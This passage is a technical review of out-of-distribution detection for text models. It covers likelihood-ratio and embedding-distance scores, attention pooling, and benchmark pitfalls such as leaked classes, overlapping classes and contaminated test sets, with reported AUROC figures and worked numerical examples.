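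The untuned model's weakness on new classes also depends on how the text is embedded. In their main experiments, both Chen and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues used the embedding of the marker at the start of the text. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged the token vectors of the first and last layers, the untuned model missed 47.5 percent of texts from new classes, down from 70.7 percent, but its miss rate under background shift rose by 6 percentage points. Uppaal and colleagues had found that averaging the tokens made almost no difference, but they tried it only on the newsgroup pairs, where there was hardly any room for improvement.

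Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining on all out-of-distribution data is more conservative than abstaining only where the classifier is likely to be wrong. On SST-2 reviews, the more conservative policy discards mostly correct answers.

### The same comparison with larger models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* repeats the comparison using LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the small version of RoBERTa has about 125 million). Without fine-tuning and using the Mahalanobis distance, the smallest LLaMA model missed no texts from other tasks, whether the reference was 20 Newsgroups or SST-2. The large RoBERTa missed 0.2 percent with 20 Newsgroups and 15.2 percent with SST-2. Detection of texts from other tasks is therefore also near-perfect with SST-2's short reviews as the reference, provided the model is good enough, although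 the OOD datasets differ from those reviews in much more than their labels.

Unseen classes remained difficult to detect. With half of CLINC150's banking intents withheld, the smallest untuned LLaMA model missed 56.8 percent of the withheld requests, and the largest untuned model missed 25.5 percent. Fine-tuning the smallest model was about as effective as using the largest, lowering its miss rate to 23.1 percent. On travel intents, fine-tuning lowered the smallest model's miss rate from 68.0 to 4.5 percent.

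Fine-tuning also barely harmed the detection of foreign texts, which seems to be due to the method used. The researchers trained LLaMA to generate the class name as text instead of adding a new output layer for the classes. The reference texts still formed class clusters, but foreign texts stayed clearly separate from them. When the researchers added an ordinary classification layer to LLaMA instead, detection declined as it had for Uppaal and colleagues. Generating a label is close to what the model did in pre-training, so its embeddings may have to change less.

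Both versions used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) had already compared LoRA and similar techniques with full fine-tuning on three intent datasets, but only with a classification layer on top.

More recent work often skips fine-tuning and runs detectors directly on ready-made embeddings. Ganguly and colleagues, for instance, used a text-embedding model from the Qwen3 family. *Text-ADBench* (2025) applies this approach to tests in which the unfamiliar class comes from the same dataset as the familiar ones. One test treats posts from a newsgroup for classified adverts as abnormal and posts from the other nineteen newsgroups as normal. Another treats positive reviews as normal and negative ones as abnormal.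 The adverts have a recognisable format, but the two kinds of review differ only in the opinion they express. In the untuned RoBERTa, the centres of the positive and negative IMDB reviews were just 0.6 degrees apart.

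## Large language models whose fine-tuned and original versions are compared

GNOME averages two distances, one from a model before fine-tuning and one from after. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* also uses both versions of a model, but it compares how probable a text is under each. The models are Llama 2 (7 or 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They are fine-tuned with more next-token prediction on the reference texts, so the method needs no labels.

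### Subtracting one log-likelihood from another

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is a sum over tokens. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_1$ the fine-tuned one, the score is

$$s_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p_1(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log p_0(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_1(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big]$$

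This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio $p_0(x)/p_1(x)$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, justifies its use. If every text comes from one of two distributions, $p_{\text{in}}$ or $p_{\text{out}}$, and a detector may flag only a fixed share of ID texts, it catches the most OOD texts by flagging the texts with the highest $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$.

The fine-tuned model estimates $p_{\text{in}}$. Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so the researchers use the original model instead because it has learned from a huge variety of human writing. A detector that uses only one model's likelihood implicitly assumes that all token strings are equally likely as OOD inputs, even though nearly all of them are gibberish.

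The subtraction removes whatever makes a text improbable under both models, leaving the effect of fine-tuning on the predictions. If an unusual surname has a log-probability of −12 under both, it contributes nothing to the score. If the log-probability of "screenplay" rises from −8 to −5 after fine-tuning on film reviews, the word contributes −3.

The log-likelihoods below are invented. The film website has fine-tuned a language model on its reviews, and three texts arrive.

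| Text | Tokens | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film review | 100 | −300 | −250 | −50 |
| Film review full of unusual names | 100 | −420 | −365 | −55 |
| Motorcycle question | 14 | −40 | −44 | +4 |

The motorcycle question has the highest total likelihood under the fine-tuned model because it is short, so it looks the most familiar by that measure. Dividing by length gives 2.5 units of improbability per token for the ordinary review, 3.1 for the question and 3.7 for the review with the names, so a detector based on perplexity would flag that review before the question. Only the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' scores classifies both reviews as familiar.

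If both models exactly matched the distributions they represent, adding the score to the logarithm of the prior odds would give the logarithm of the odds that a text is OOD. When 1 text in 100 is OOD, the log prior odds are −4.6, so a text with a score of +4 would have about a 36 percent probability of being OOD. Real models only approximate the two distributions, so engineers would still set the threshold on held-out reviews.

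The subtraction doesn't completely remove the effect of length. A ten-token review that gained as much per token as the ordinary, full-length review would score −5, much closer to the motorcycle question's score than to the ordinary review's.

### Far pairs, and a ranking the wrong way round

The researchers took over Uppaal and colleagues' pairs, with 20 Newsgroups as the reference. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over five runs.

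| OOD texts | Llama 2 7B, plain likelihood | Llama 2 7B, ratio | Mistral 7B, plain likelihood | Mistral 7B, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.995 |
| MNLI | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.024 | 0.996 |
| RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 | 0.074 | 0.997 |
| Multi30K | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.995 |
| NewsCategory | 0.014 | 1.000 | 0.019 | 0.997 |
| IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.999 |

Plain likelihood rated an SST-2 review as more familiar than a newsgroup post in more than 99 percent of comparisons. The researchers point to the length of the posts as an explanation. They also connect the result with earlier findings that generative image models gave some out-of-distribution images higher likelihoods than their training images.

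Plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.008 on SST-2, so reversing its sign would give 0.992. Since total likelihood depends heavily on length, a rule that flagged short texts would probably do very well on five of these six pairs. Zhou and colleagues' grid doesn't include a trivial baseline like this.

The ratio may also benefit from text length. If fine-tuning improves the prediction of newsgroup text by 0.5 per token, a post of 289 tokens scores about −145, while a text of 20 tokens stays near zero unless the two models assign its tokens very different probabilities. IMDB is the most useful comparison here because its reviews are nearly as long as the newsgroup posts. The ratio separated the two perfectly, but the untuned RoBERTa had already reached 0.990, so there was little room for improvement.

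### Unsupported requests and spam

Length is less of a problem with requests to an assistant. The researchers used three datasets of such requests, ROSTD, CLINC150 and SNIPS, to compare the ratio with a Mahalanobis detector by Podolskiy and colleagues (2021), which, unlike the ratio, uses the intent labels. ROSTD and CLINC150 include requests that their creators designated as OOD. For SNIPS, the researchers withheld two of the seven intents.

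| Requests | Llama 2 7B, plain likelihood | Llama 2 7B, ratio | Mahalanobis with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio was clearly worse than the labelled detector on CLINC150, and the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller one. The researchers suggest that 150 intents give the labelled detector more information than the handful in the other two datasets. The way the ratio works is consistent with this. Fine-tuning on CLINC150 trains a model on the general form of requests to an assistant, so the fine-tuned model may predict "create a contact labeled mom" better than the original does, even though the request fits none of the intents. That would push the request's score towards the familiar side.

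Jin and colleagues (2022) had already tried the likelihood ratio with GPT-2, an older model, and found it worse than their contrastive method. When the likelihood-ratio researchers reran that contrastive method on CLINC150, the hardest of the three datasets, it scored 0.902, so the ratio has only a small lead there even with the newer models.

For spam, the researchers first fine-tuned the model only on ordinary messages. In a second version, they also fine-tuned the original model on spam. The figures are AUROCs for Llama 2 7B.

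| Messages | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Ratio, with a model tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| LingSpam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |

Plain likelihood did better than the ratio on SMS messages and, narrowly, on SpamAssassin. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, and the SpamAssassin emails contain a lot of header information. The misspellings and headers are improbable under the original model too, so the subtraction cancels them, as it did the surnames in the film review. Length may also have helped the plain likelihood, as it helped one of Saghir's scores on spam.

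The last column shows how much the results depend on the model that stands in for $p_{\text{out}}$. A model tuned on spam is a much better stand-in, but the detector is then built using examples of what it is meant to detect.

### Questions to a specialised model

The researchers also tested Llama 2 models that other groups had fine-tuned to answer questions about mathematics, law or medicine. The reference was a specialist question set, and the OOD inputs were general questions. The ratio failed badly when they computed it on the question alone. With competition mathematics as the reference and BoolQ's yes-or-no questions as the OOD inputs, its AUROC was 0.13.

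They attribute this to short questions carrying little information. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one so far below it. An AUROC this low means the general questions consistently looked more familiar than the mathematical ones. One possible cause is that developers often train such models only on the answers, so fine-tuning may not make mathematical questions more predictable.

They address this by having the fine-tuned model answer first, then computing the ratio on the answer. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, the mathematics model calculated the percentage of states that have one, multiplied it by 50 and answered 30. Such an answer is easier to recognise as out of place than the question. The AUROC rose to 0.61 on the mathematics and BoolQ pair, and from 0.39 to 0.89 with a law model and the same general questions.

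Conditioning the answer on the question worked even better for the mathematics model, with a score of 0.75, but the score fell to 0.13 for the law model. The researchers recommend the answer-only version because it was the only one of the four that stayed above 0.5 throughout. They chose it after seeing the test results, so the recommendation needs to be confirmed on other models.

### Distances in larger models

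*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* uses the earlier LLaMA series and computes each score from a single model. It compares MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. Each embedding is the vector of the last token.

MSP and energy are calculated from class scores, but LLaMA generates the class name as text, so the researchers used the probability or logit of the first token of each class name. They renamed any classes whose names began with the same token. The table gives AUROCs for the smallest model before and after fine-tuning.

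| Score | SST-2, other tasks | 20 Newsgroups, other tasks | CLINC150 banking, withheld intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.991 → 0.993 | 0.997 → 0.995 | 0.896 → 0.958 |
| Cosine | 0.990 → 0.993 | 0.998 → 0.993 | 0.891 → 0.964 |
| MSP | 0.905 → 0.947 | 0.441 → 0.959 | 0.720 → 0.936 |
| Energy | 0.368 → 0.961 | 0.571 → 0.968 | 0.722 → 0.930 |

Before fine-tuning, MSP and energy are unreliable because the model hasn't been trained to follow a newsgroup post with the name of its subject. The two distances don't depend on the model's answer.

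The cosine distance also needs very little data. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on one example per newsgroup, the cosine distance scored 0.991, although the model put only 46 percent of posts in the right group. The Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 0.5 because a single example is its own class mean, which leaves no spread to scale the distance by.

The researchers attribute the strong performance of cosine distance to the geometry of the embeddings. On CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between two requests was 0.47 in the smallest LLaMA, an angle of about 62 degrees. In the large RoBERTa the angle was about 2 degrees, so the cosine can vary only slightly.

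This explains the cosine score better than it explains the general advantage of larger models. Small angles should matter much less for the Mahalanobis distance, which scales by the spread. But with that distance, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored only 0.821 on the withheld banking intents, while LLaMA scored 0.958. When bank balances were among the known intents, RoBERTa accepted most requests about bills, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected them, though it still accepted "what is the balance on my bills". LLaMA probably represents the difference between a bill and a balance more clearly, regardless of how small the angles are.

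### When the model writes a text instead of choosing a label

A summarisation model does not assign articles to classes, but an article can still be unlike those it was trained on. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) laid the groundwork for detecting such articles in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. When given CNN articles, the model often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

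An obvious measure of how unfamiliar an article is to the model is the perplexity of the summary the model writes for it. By this measure, CNN and Daily Mail articles were slightly more familiar than the BBC articles in XSUM, with an AUROC of 0.424. Ren and colleagues used embeddings instead. They averaged the token vectors of each article or summary, fitted a single Gaussian to the XSUM averages, and measured the Mahalanobis distance from each new average to the Gaussian's centre.

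Their main score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance, measured from the centre of C4, a large and varied sample of web text:

$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x) = d_{\text{XSUM}}(x) - d_{\text{C4}}(x)$$

For a Gaussian distribution, the Mahalanobis distance is twice the negative log-density, plus a constant. The relative distance is the distance from the XSUM centre minus the distance from the C4 centre, so half of it equals $\log p_{\text{C4}} - \log p_{\text{XSUM}}$ plus a constant. This has the same form as the likelihood ratio, but uses embeddings instead of tokens. An oddly written BBC article might lie 900 from the XSUM centre and 950 from the C4 centre, while a chat transcript lies 800 from the XSUM centre and 700 from the C4 centre. The plain distance from the XSUM centre would flag the article first, but the relative distance is −50 for the article and +100 for the transcript,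 so it would flag the transcript first.

| OOD texts | Perplexity of the summary | Distance, article | Relative distance, article | Relative distance, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| SAMSum (casual dialogues) | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

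The relative distance helps most with other publishers' news, where the shift is smallest. A simple classifier trained to separate XSUM from C4 embeddings did even better on CNN articles, at 0.997, but it gave news and dialogues heavily overlapping scores. The relative distance placed other publishers' news between the BBC articles and the dialogues, which is more useful when the response should depend on how unfamiliar a text is.

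Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores could identify which summaries are worth showing. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets, and the researchers compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation, where 0 means no relation. They reversed the scores so that a positive value means that familiar or probable outputs got better ratings. Within XSUM, which contains BBC articles, the summary's relative distance was little help in picking out bad summaries, with a correlation of 0.053, and perplexity did better at 0.256. Over all four datasets together, relative distance had the higher correlation, 0.385 against 0.300 for perplexity. Adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two scores gave 0.415.

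In translation, none of the scores detected legal texts as out-of-distribution (OOD), and the relative distance did worse than guessing, at 0.389 on the English input. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal test set also occurred in the training data, a larger share than for any other set. The model also translated the legal texts well. A test that labels texts as OOD by their source would therefore count it as an error if a detector accepted them, even though accepting them would be right for anyone who wanted a translation.

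### Weighting tokens instead of averaging them

Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide what is unusual about the text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts and two-dimensional embeddings. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

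AP-OOD replaces the average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. The detector learns $M$ direction vectors $w_j$. For each direction, the weight of a token grows with how strongly its embedding points that way. If the columns of $Z$ are the token embeddings of one text, and those of $\tilde Z$ the token embeddings of all training texts, the distance is

$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left( w_j^\top Z\, \text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w_j) - w_j^\top \tilde Z\, \text{softmax}(\beta \tilde Z^\top w_j) \right)^2$$

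The first term is the weighted average for the text along direction $j$, and the second is the same quantity for the training data. All tokens get equal weight when $\beta = 0$. The formula can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance if it uses as many directions as there are coordinates.

The toy example uses one direction, $w = (1, 1)$, and $\beta = 1$. The tokens of a familiar text have dot products of 2 and −2 with $w$, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the weighted average is 1.93. The training data also give 1.93, so the distance is 0. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a dot product of 0 with $w$, so their weighted average is 0 and the distance is 1.93² ≈ 3.7.

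Training adjusts the directions so that familiar texts get small distances. A second term in the loss keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. The language model stays unchanged. The method can use out-of-distribution (OOD) examples but does not need them.

Hofmann and colleagues tested it on Ren and colleagues' two tasks. The table gives its average FPR95 (the share of out-of-distribution texts accepted) alongside that of the best competing detector in each setting.

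| Task and embeddings | Best competitor | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, articles | Deep SVDD, 27.84% | 4.67% |
| Summarisation, summaries | Deep SVDD, 32.33% | 16.26% |
| Translation, English input | Nearest neighbour, 80.27% | 75.25% |
| Translation, French output | Perplexity, 77.08% | 70.37% |

Deep SVDD learns to map familiar texts close to a single point. Nearly all of AP-OOD's gain on articles comes from those by other news publishers. The share of CNN and Daily Mail articles accepted as familiar fell from 74.2 to 12.9 percent, while the share for Reddit stories and dialogues was already below 1 percent.

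The gain on summaries is less certain, because the baseline scored much lower than in the original work. Using the plain Mahalanobis distance on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.944, while Hofmann and colleagues got 0.627. This may be because Ren and colleagues fitted their distribution to summaries written by people, whereas AP-OOD's procedure uses the embeddings of generated summaries. On the four datasets that both papers used, Ren and colleagues' figures average 0.962 and AP-OOD's average 0.964.

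### Why translation is harder

Hofmann and colleagues explain why perplexity is competitive with the embedding scores in translation but not in summarisation. A source sentence has few correct translations, so high perplexity suggests that something is wrong. But an article has many good summaries, so perplexity can be high even when the article is familiar.

The argument is reasonable, but Ren and colleagues' results don't fit it. On the same eight translation test sets, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.46 in their paper and 0.72 in Hofmann and colleagues' newer one. On computing texts, the figures were 0.34 and 0.91. Ren and colleagues trained their translation model for 2 million steps, and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000. Perplexity may therefore be a good detector only for some translation models, and the nature of the task can't fully explain how well it works.

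AP-OOD itself accepts 70 percent of OOD texts, which a strong baseline does not explain either. Three of the eight test sets come from the same series of translation competitions as the training data and consist of news or discussions of news, so their sentences may hardly differ from the training data. Without those three, AP-OOD still accepts 61 percent of OOD texts on average. Ren and colleagues note that single sentences vary less between datasets than whole documents do. A short sentence also has fewer tokens, so there is less to gain from weighting them better.

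Comparing with background text may help more here than improving the weighting. Ren and colleagues' relative distance averaged an AUROC of 0.83 on the English side of those eight sets, while AP-OOD without OOD examples reached 0.75. These results are only suggestive, because the models differ and the relative distance has the advantage of a large sample of general web text.

### Texts that were probably in the pre-training data

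20 Newsgroups, IMDB and SST-2 have been freely available online for years, so Llama and Mistral were probably pre-trained on at least some of their texts. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes how researchers could previously keep datasets separate by training a small model on one and testing it on another. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data blurry for models trained on web-scale data.

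The likelihood ratio partly depends on the text the original model was trained on. That model can stand in for out-of-distribution (OOD) text only if it has learned from many kinds of writing, including the kinds it will later be given. The method therefore relies on the model having learned from photo captions in general, but the result would be distorted if the model had memorised the captions in the test set.

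Memorised ID texts make the detector look worse. Suppose the ordinary film review in the invented example had appeared so often in the pre-training data that both models could nearly recite it. Both might give it a log-likelihood of around −20, so the difference would rise from −50 to about 0, close to that of the motorcycle question. Memorised OOD texts could make the detector look better if fine-tuning on reviews weakened the memory and lowered their likelihood. The two papers that tested likelihood-ratio scores and LLaMA distances report no check for overlap between the test texts and the pre-training data.

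When the fine-tuning task is the reference, inputs outside it count as OOD, but the system may still be able to answer them correctly. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* proposes using the score to choose which model responds, so that a legal question goes to the law model and a general one goes to the original model instead of being rejected.

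A general assistant has no single task that defines which inputs are in-distribution. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the term is ambiguous because developers often keep the training data secret and train the assistant in several phases. Some recent work still chooses a reference dataset. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), for example, uses OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It treats other school science questions as a small shift and law or medical questions as a large one. These are all question-answering benchmarks, so format helps a detector less than it does in telling film reviews from photo captions.

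Other researchers look for wrong answers directly, without a reference for comparison. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats predicting each token as a classification, with the vocabulary as the classes. It computes an OOD-style score at every step, averages the scores over the answer and flags high averages as likely hallucinations. It starts from the premise that the training-data statistics needed for the usual distance scores are impractical to estimate for a large language model.

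For detectors that keep a reference, researchers could reduce the problem of memorised texts by collecting new reviews and requests after a model's pre-training ends. Both sets would have to be new, because replacing only the OOD texts would leave memorised texts in the reference.

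## A benchmark in which the "unfamiliar" class had been used in training

Researchers can rarely check what data a language model was pre-trained on, but they choose the fine-tuning data themselves and can still make mistakes with it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, because the class labelled out-of-distribution had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, so its results still need independent confirmation.

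### Why the leak inverts the score

The Tobacco benchmark consists of documents sorted by type, such as memos, forms and résumés. Balachandran used LayoutLMv3, a model that reads the words and layout of a page, and treated memos as the OOD class. The detector switches off random sets of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and records how the document's embedding changes. After 25 rounds of this, it has 77 numbers per document. The OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from the centre of the training documents.

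The table gives AUROCs averaged over five runs. The supervised reader in the last row is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups. It shows whether the 77 numbers contain the information a detector would need, but it can't serve as a detector itself because its training requires examples of the unfamiliar class.

| Score | Memos in the training data | Memos removed, model retrained |
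|---|---|---|
| Detector based on switching off heads | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on ordinary embeddings | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbour on ordinary embeddings | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Supervised reader | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The detector computes its centre and spread from a set of familiar documents, called the fit set. The fit set included memos, so a low OOD score for a memo was correct, but the benchmark counted it as an error.

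That explains why detection failed, but not why the AUROC fell below 0.5. Suppose a detector uses a single coordinate, with training résumés close to −4, memos close to 0 and forms close to 4, and scores each document by its distance from the centre of the fit set, which is 0. If a researcher labels memos as OOD, every memo scores near 0 and every résumé and form scores near 4, so the AUROC is 0. If the researcher labels forms or résumés as OOD instead, that class outranks the memos and ties with the remaining class, so the AUROC is 0.75. The average over the three classes is 0.5, as expected when the OOD and in-distribution groups are both familiar. A leaked class falls below 0.5 when it lies nearer the centre than the other classes, which was probably true of the memos.

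Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. The quick way kept the model and the fit set but replaced memos with advertisements, which the model had never been trained on. The AUROC rose to 0.936. The thorough way is the leave-class-out protocol:

1. Delete every example of one class from the fine-tuning data and the fit set.
2. Fine-tune a new model on the remaining classes.
3. Fit the detector on the remaining classes and test it on the deleted one.
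4. Repeat with other classes and other random seeds.

Balachandran trained 20 models this way, five for each of four document types. Besides the 0.911 for memos, the detector scored 0.888 on résumés, 0.891 on forms and 0.818 on scientific documents.

It isn't clear how common the mistake is. The original head-masking study withheld advertisements correctly, and the low score on memos first appeared in an earlier audit by Balachandran. A later check of 24 standard pairs of image datasets found no leak of this kind. The OOD images in such pairs come from a different dataset, so they don't normally include a trained class. The risk is greater when researchers split a single dataset, as they do with CLINC150 and 20 Newsgroups.

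### A test that needs no retraining

Leave-class-out requires a new model for every suspected class. Balachandran proposes a test that takes less compute because it uses embeddings the auditor already has. It flags a benchmark when the supervised linear reader's AUROC is at least 0.95 but the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores is below 0.65. Balachandran reasons that fine-tuning has taught the model to separate a trained class from the others, so the reader should detect it almost perfectly, while a detector with that class in its fit set should not. A class the model has never seen may be hard for both to detect.

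To validate the test, Balachandran fine-tuned two kinds of image model on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and created leaks on purpose.

| Source of the "OOD" images | Cases | AUROC of the better detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained class, left in the fit set | 20 | 0.25–0.78 | 18 |
| The same class and model, class removed from the fit set | 20 | 0.81–1.00 | 0 |
| Another dataset | 12 | 0.64–1.00 | 1 |

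The test found 18 of 20 leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean cases. Both misses involved the cat class of CIFAR-10, which lies far enough from the centre to look somewhat unfamiliar even when it is in the fit set, like the forms in the example above. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 model with CIFAR-10 as OOD, a pair that is hard to separate even without a leak. All 52 cases come from four fine-tuned models, so 18 out of 20 is a rough estimate of the share of leaks the test would find elsewhere.

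The experiment also provides little evidence about the supervised half of the rule, because the reader scored at least 0.94 in every case, clean or leaked, and dropping the 0.95 condition would have produced the same 18 and 31. It does show that leaving a trained class in the fit set badly damages unsupervised detection. The test worked less well on the real Tobacco leak. It flagged the memos in only two of five runs when applied to ordinary embeddings. It clearly flagged them when applied to the 77 numbers, but that version also flagged three of five clean classes when Balachandran tried it on images.

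Balachandran considers the contrast between the first two rows the most reliable sign of a leak. In all 20 pairs, removing the class from the fit set raised the AUROC by at least 0.2. But an auditor who can remove a class from the fit set already knows it was there. The threshold test is more useful when someone has published embeddings and scores without a clear record of the training data. Removing a class from the fit set also doesn't make it new to the model, which has already learned features that distinguish it. The AUROCs of up to 1.00 in the second row therefore probably overstate how well the detectors would find a class the model had not been trained on.

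### A newsgroup that was really unseen

Balachandran repeated the leave-class-out protocol on text, with 15 RoBERTa models fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups. The three withheld groups covered Mac hardware (comp.sys.mac.hardware), guns and items for sale. The figures below are AUROCs on ordinary embeddings.

| Withheld newsgroup | Supervised reader | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mac hardware | 0.910 | 0.574 |
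| Guns | 0.918 | 0.804 |
| For sale | 0.939 | 0.704 |

Balachandran presents this as confirmation that the leak isn't specific to documents. But the text results in the paper's tables all come from clean splits. They show that the protocol can be used on text, but not how a leaked newsgroup affects the score.

Detection of the Mac hardware posts stays near chance even though the model never trained on them. 20 Newsgroups also has a PC hardware group, and posts about disks, monitors and memory can be much the same in both. The leak test correctly passed this case because the supervised reader scored only 0.910. Among the clean cases scored on ordinary embeddings, this is the only one where the supervised half of the rule changed the decision.

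The three groups also show how much the result depends on which class a researcher withholds. Zhou and colleagues averaged over randomly withheld newsgroups and got AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.79. Such an average could combine a group that the detector finds fairly well with one that it can't find at all, so a withheld-class test should report each class separately.

### When the withheld class overlaps the familiar ones

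A score can invert even without a leak. If the researcher in the one-coordinate example deletes all memos and refits the detector, the remaining résumés and forms still have their centre at 0, so the memos still score near 0 and the AUROC is still 0. A nearest-neighbour score would easily detect the memos, since the closest training document is 4 away, but it would also fail if the memos were mixed in with the forms.

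In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on three image datasets with ten classes each. They withheld each class in turn and ran three standard detectors on either the raw pixels or a learned embedding. Neither the detectors nor the embedding used class labels. On raw pixels, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 3 percent of the tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and in 43 percent on CIFAR-10. With the learned embedding, the CIFAR-10 figure was 50 percent.

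To predict when this will happen, they measure how mixed the classes are. For each input, they find its nearest neighbours and calculate the share that belong to a different class. Their index of overlap is the average of this share over all inputs. On raw pixels, it was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.76 for CIFAR-10. With ten equally common classes, neighbours chosen at random would give 0.90, so CIFAR-10's classes are almost completely mixed in pixel space. The index is only a rough guide, though. On Fashion-MNIST, it was slightly lower for the learned embedding than for pixels, but 23 percent of results were inverted with the embedding, compared with 3 percent with pixels.

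Reversing the score doesn't solve the problem. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.3 on one withheld class and 0.7 on another, reversing its score gives 0.7 and 0.3. Engineers don't know which unfamiliar class will appear, so they can't choose the direction in advance. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that this kind of test measures how the classes happen to be arranged rather than a general ability to recognise anomalies.

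Text embeddings can have the same problem. News subjects overlapped in the untuned RoBERTa, and hateful messages looked more familiar than ordinary ones in Saghir's test. Fine-tuning separates the trained classes, which usually helps, but the Mac hardware posts show that a withheld class can still overlap with a trained one.

Balachandran also tried the overlap index as a leak detector on the 52 image cases, and it separated leaked from clean cases with an AUROC of only 0.52. This was nearly inevitable, because most of the clean cases use the same embeddings and class as a leaked case and differ only in the detector's fit set, which the index does not use. The comparison shows that leaks and overlap are different faults, but not that either diagnostic is better.

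### Familiar inputs in the unfamiliar set

OOD examples in a test set can also be mislabeled. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found images of objects from the familiar classes in OOD test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to Balachandran, such images made up more than half of some sets. A detector is right to accept these images as familiar, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as a miss.

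The size of the error is easy to estimate. Suppose a share $q$ of the supposed OOD inputs is really familiar, the detector misses a share $m$ of the truly unfamiliar ones, and its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs. The measured FPR95 (the share of OOD inputs accepted) is then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = (1-q)\,m + 0.95\,q$$

CLINC150 shows how this could happen in text. If Larson and colleagues had not checked the crowd workers' out-of-scope requests by hand, $q$ would have been about 0.31 among those written in response to prompts, and a detector that actually missed 20 percent of unsupported requests would have appeared to miss 43 percent. A true AUROC of 0.95 would have appeared as 0.81, because a detector can only rank the mislabelled requests at chance. This contamination pulls a detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but, unlike a leak into the fit set, doesn't push a good detector's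 AUROC below 0.5.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that its creators inspected every image by hand. With the contamination removed, many detectors worked better than researchers had thought. Montoya (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, later found the same fault in a benchmark for locating objects in pictures. Its OOD sets contained familiar categories, including some that nobody had labelled. Text benchmarks don't seem to have had a comparable clean-up.

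### Tuning on the test

Even a clean benchmark gives misleading results if researchers choose a detector's settings using the OOD data they will report results on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used OOD images to choose which directions of the embedding entered the Mahalanobis distance, and this raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on the two others tested.

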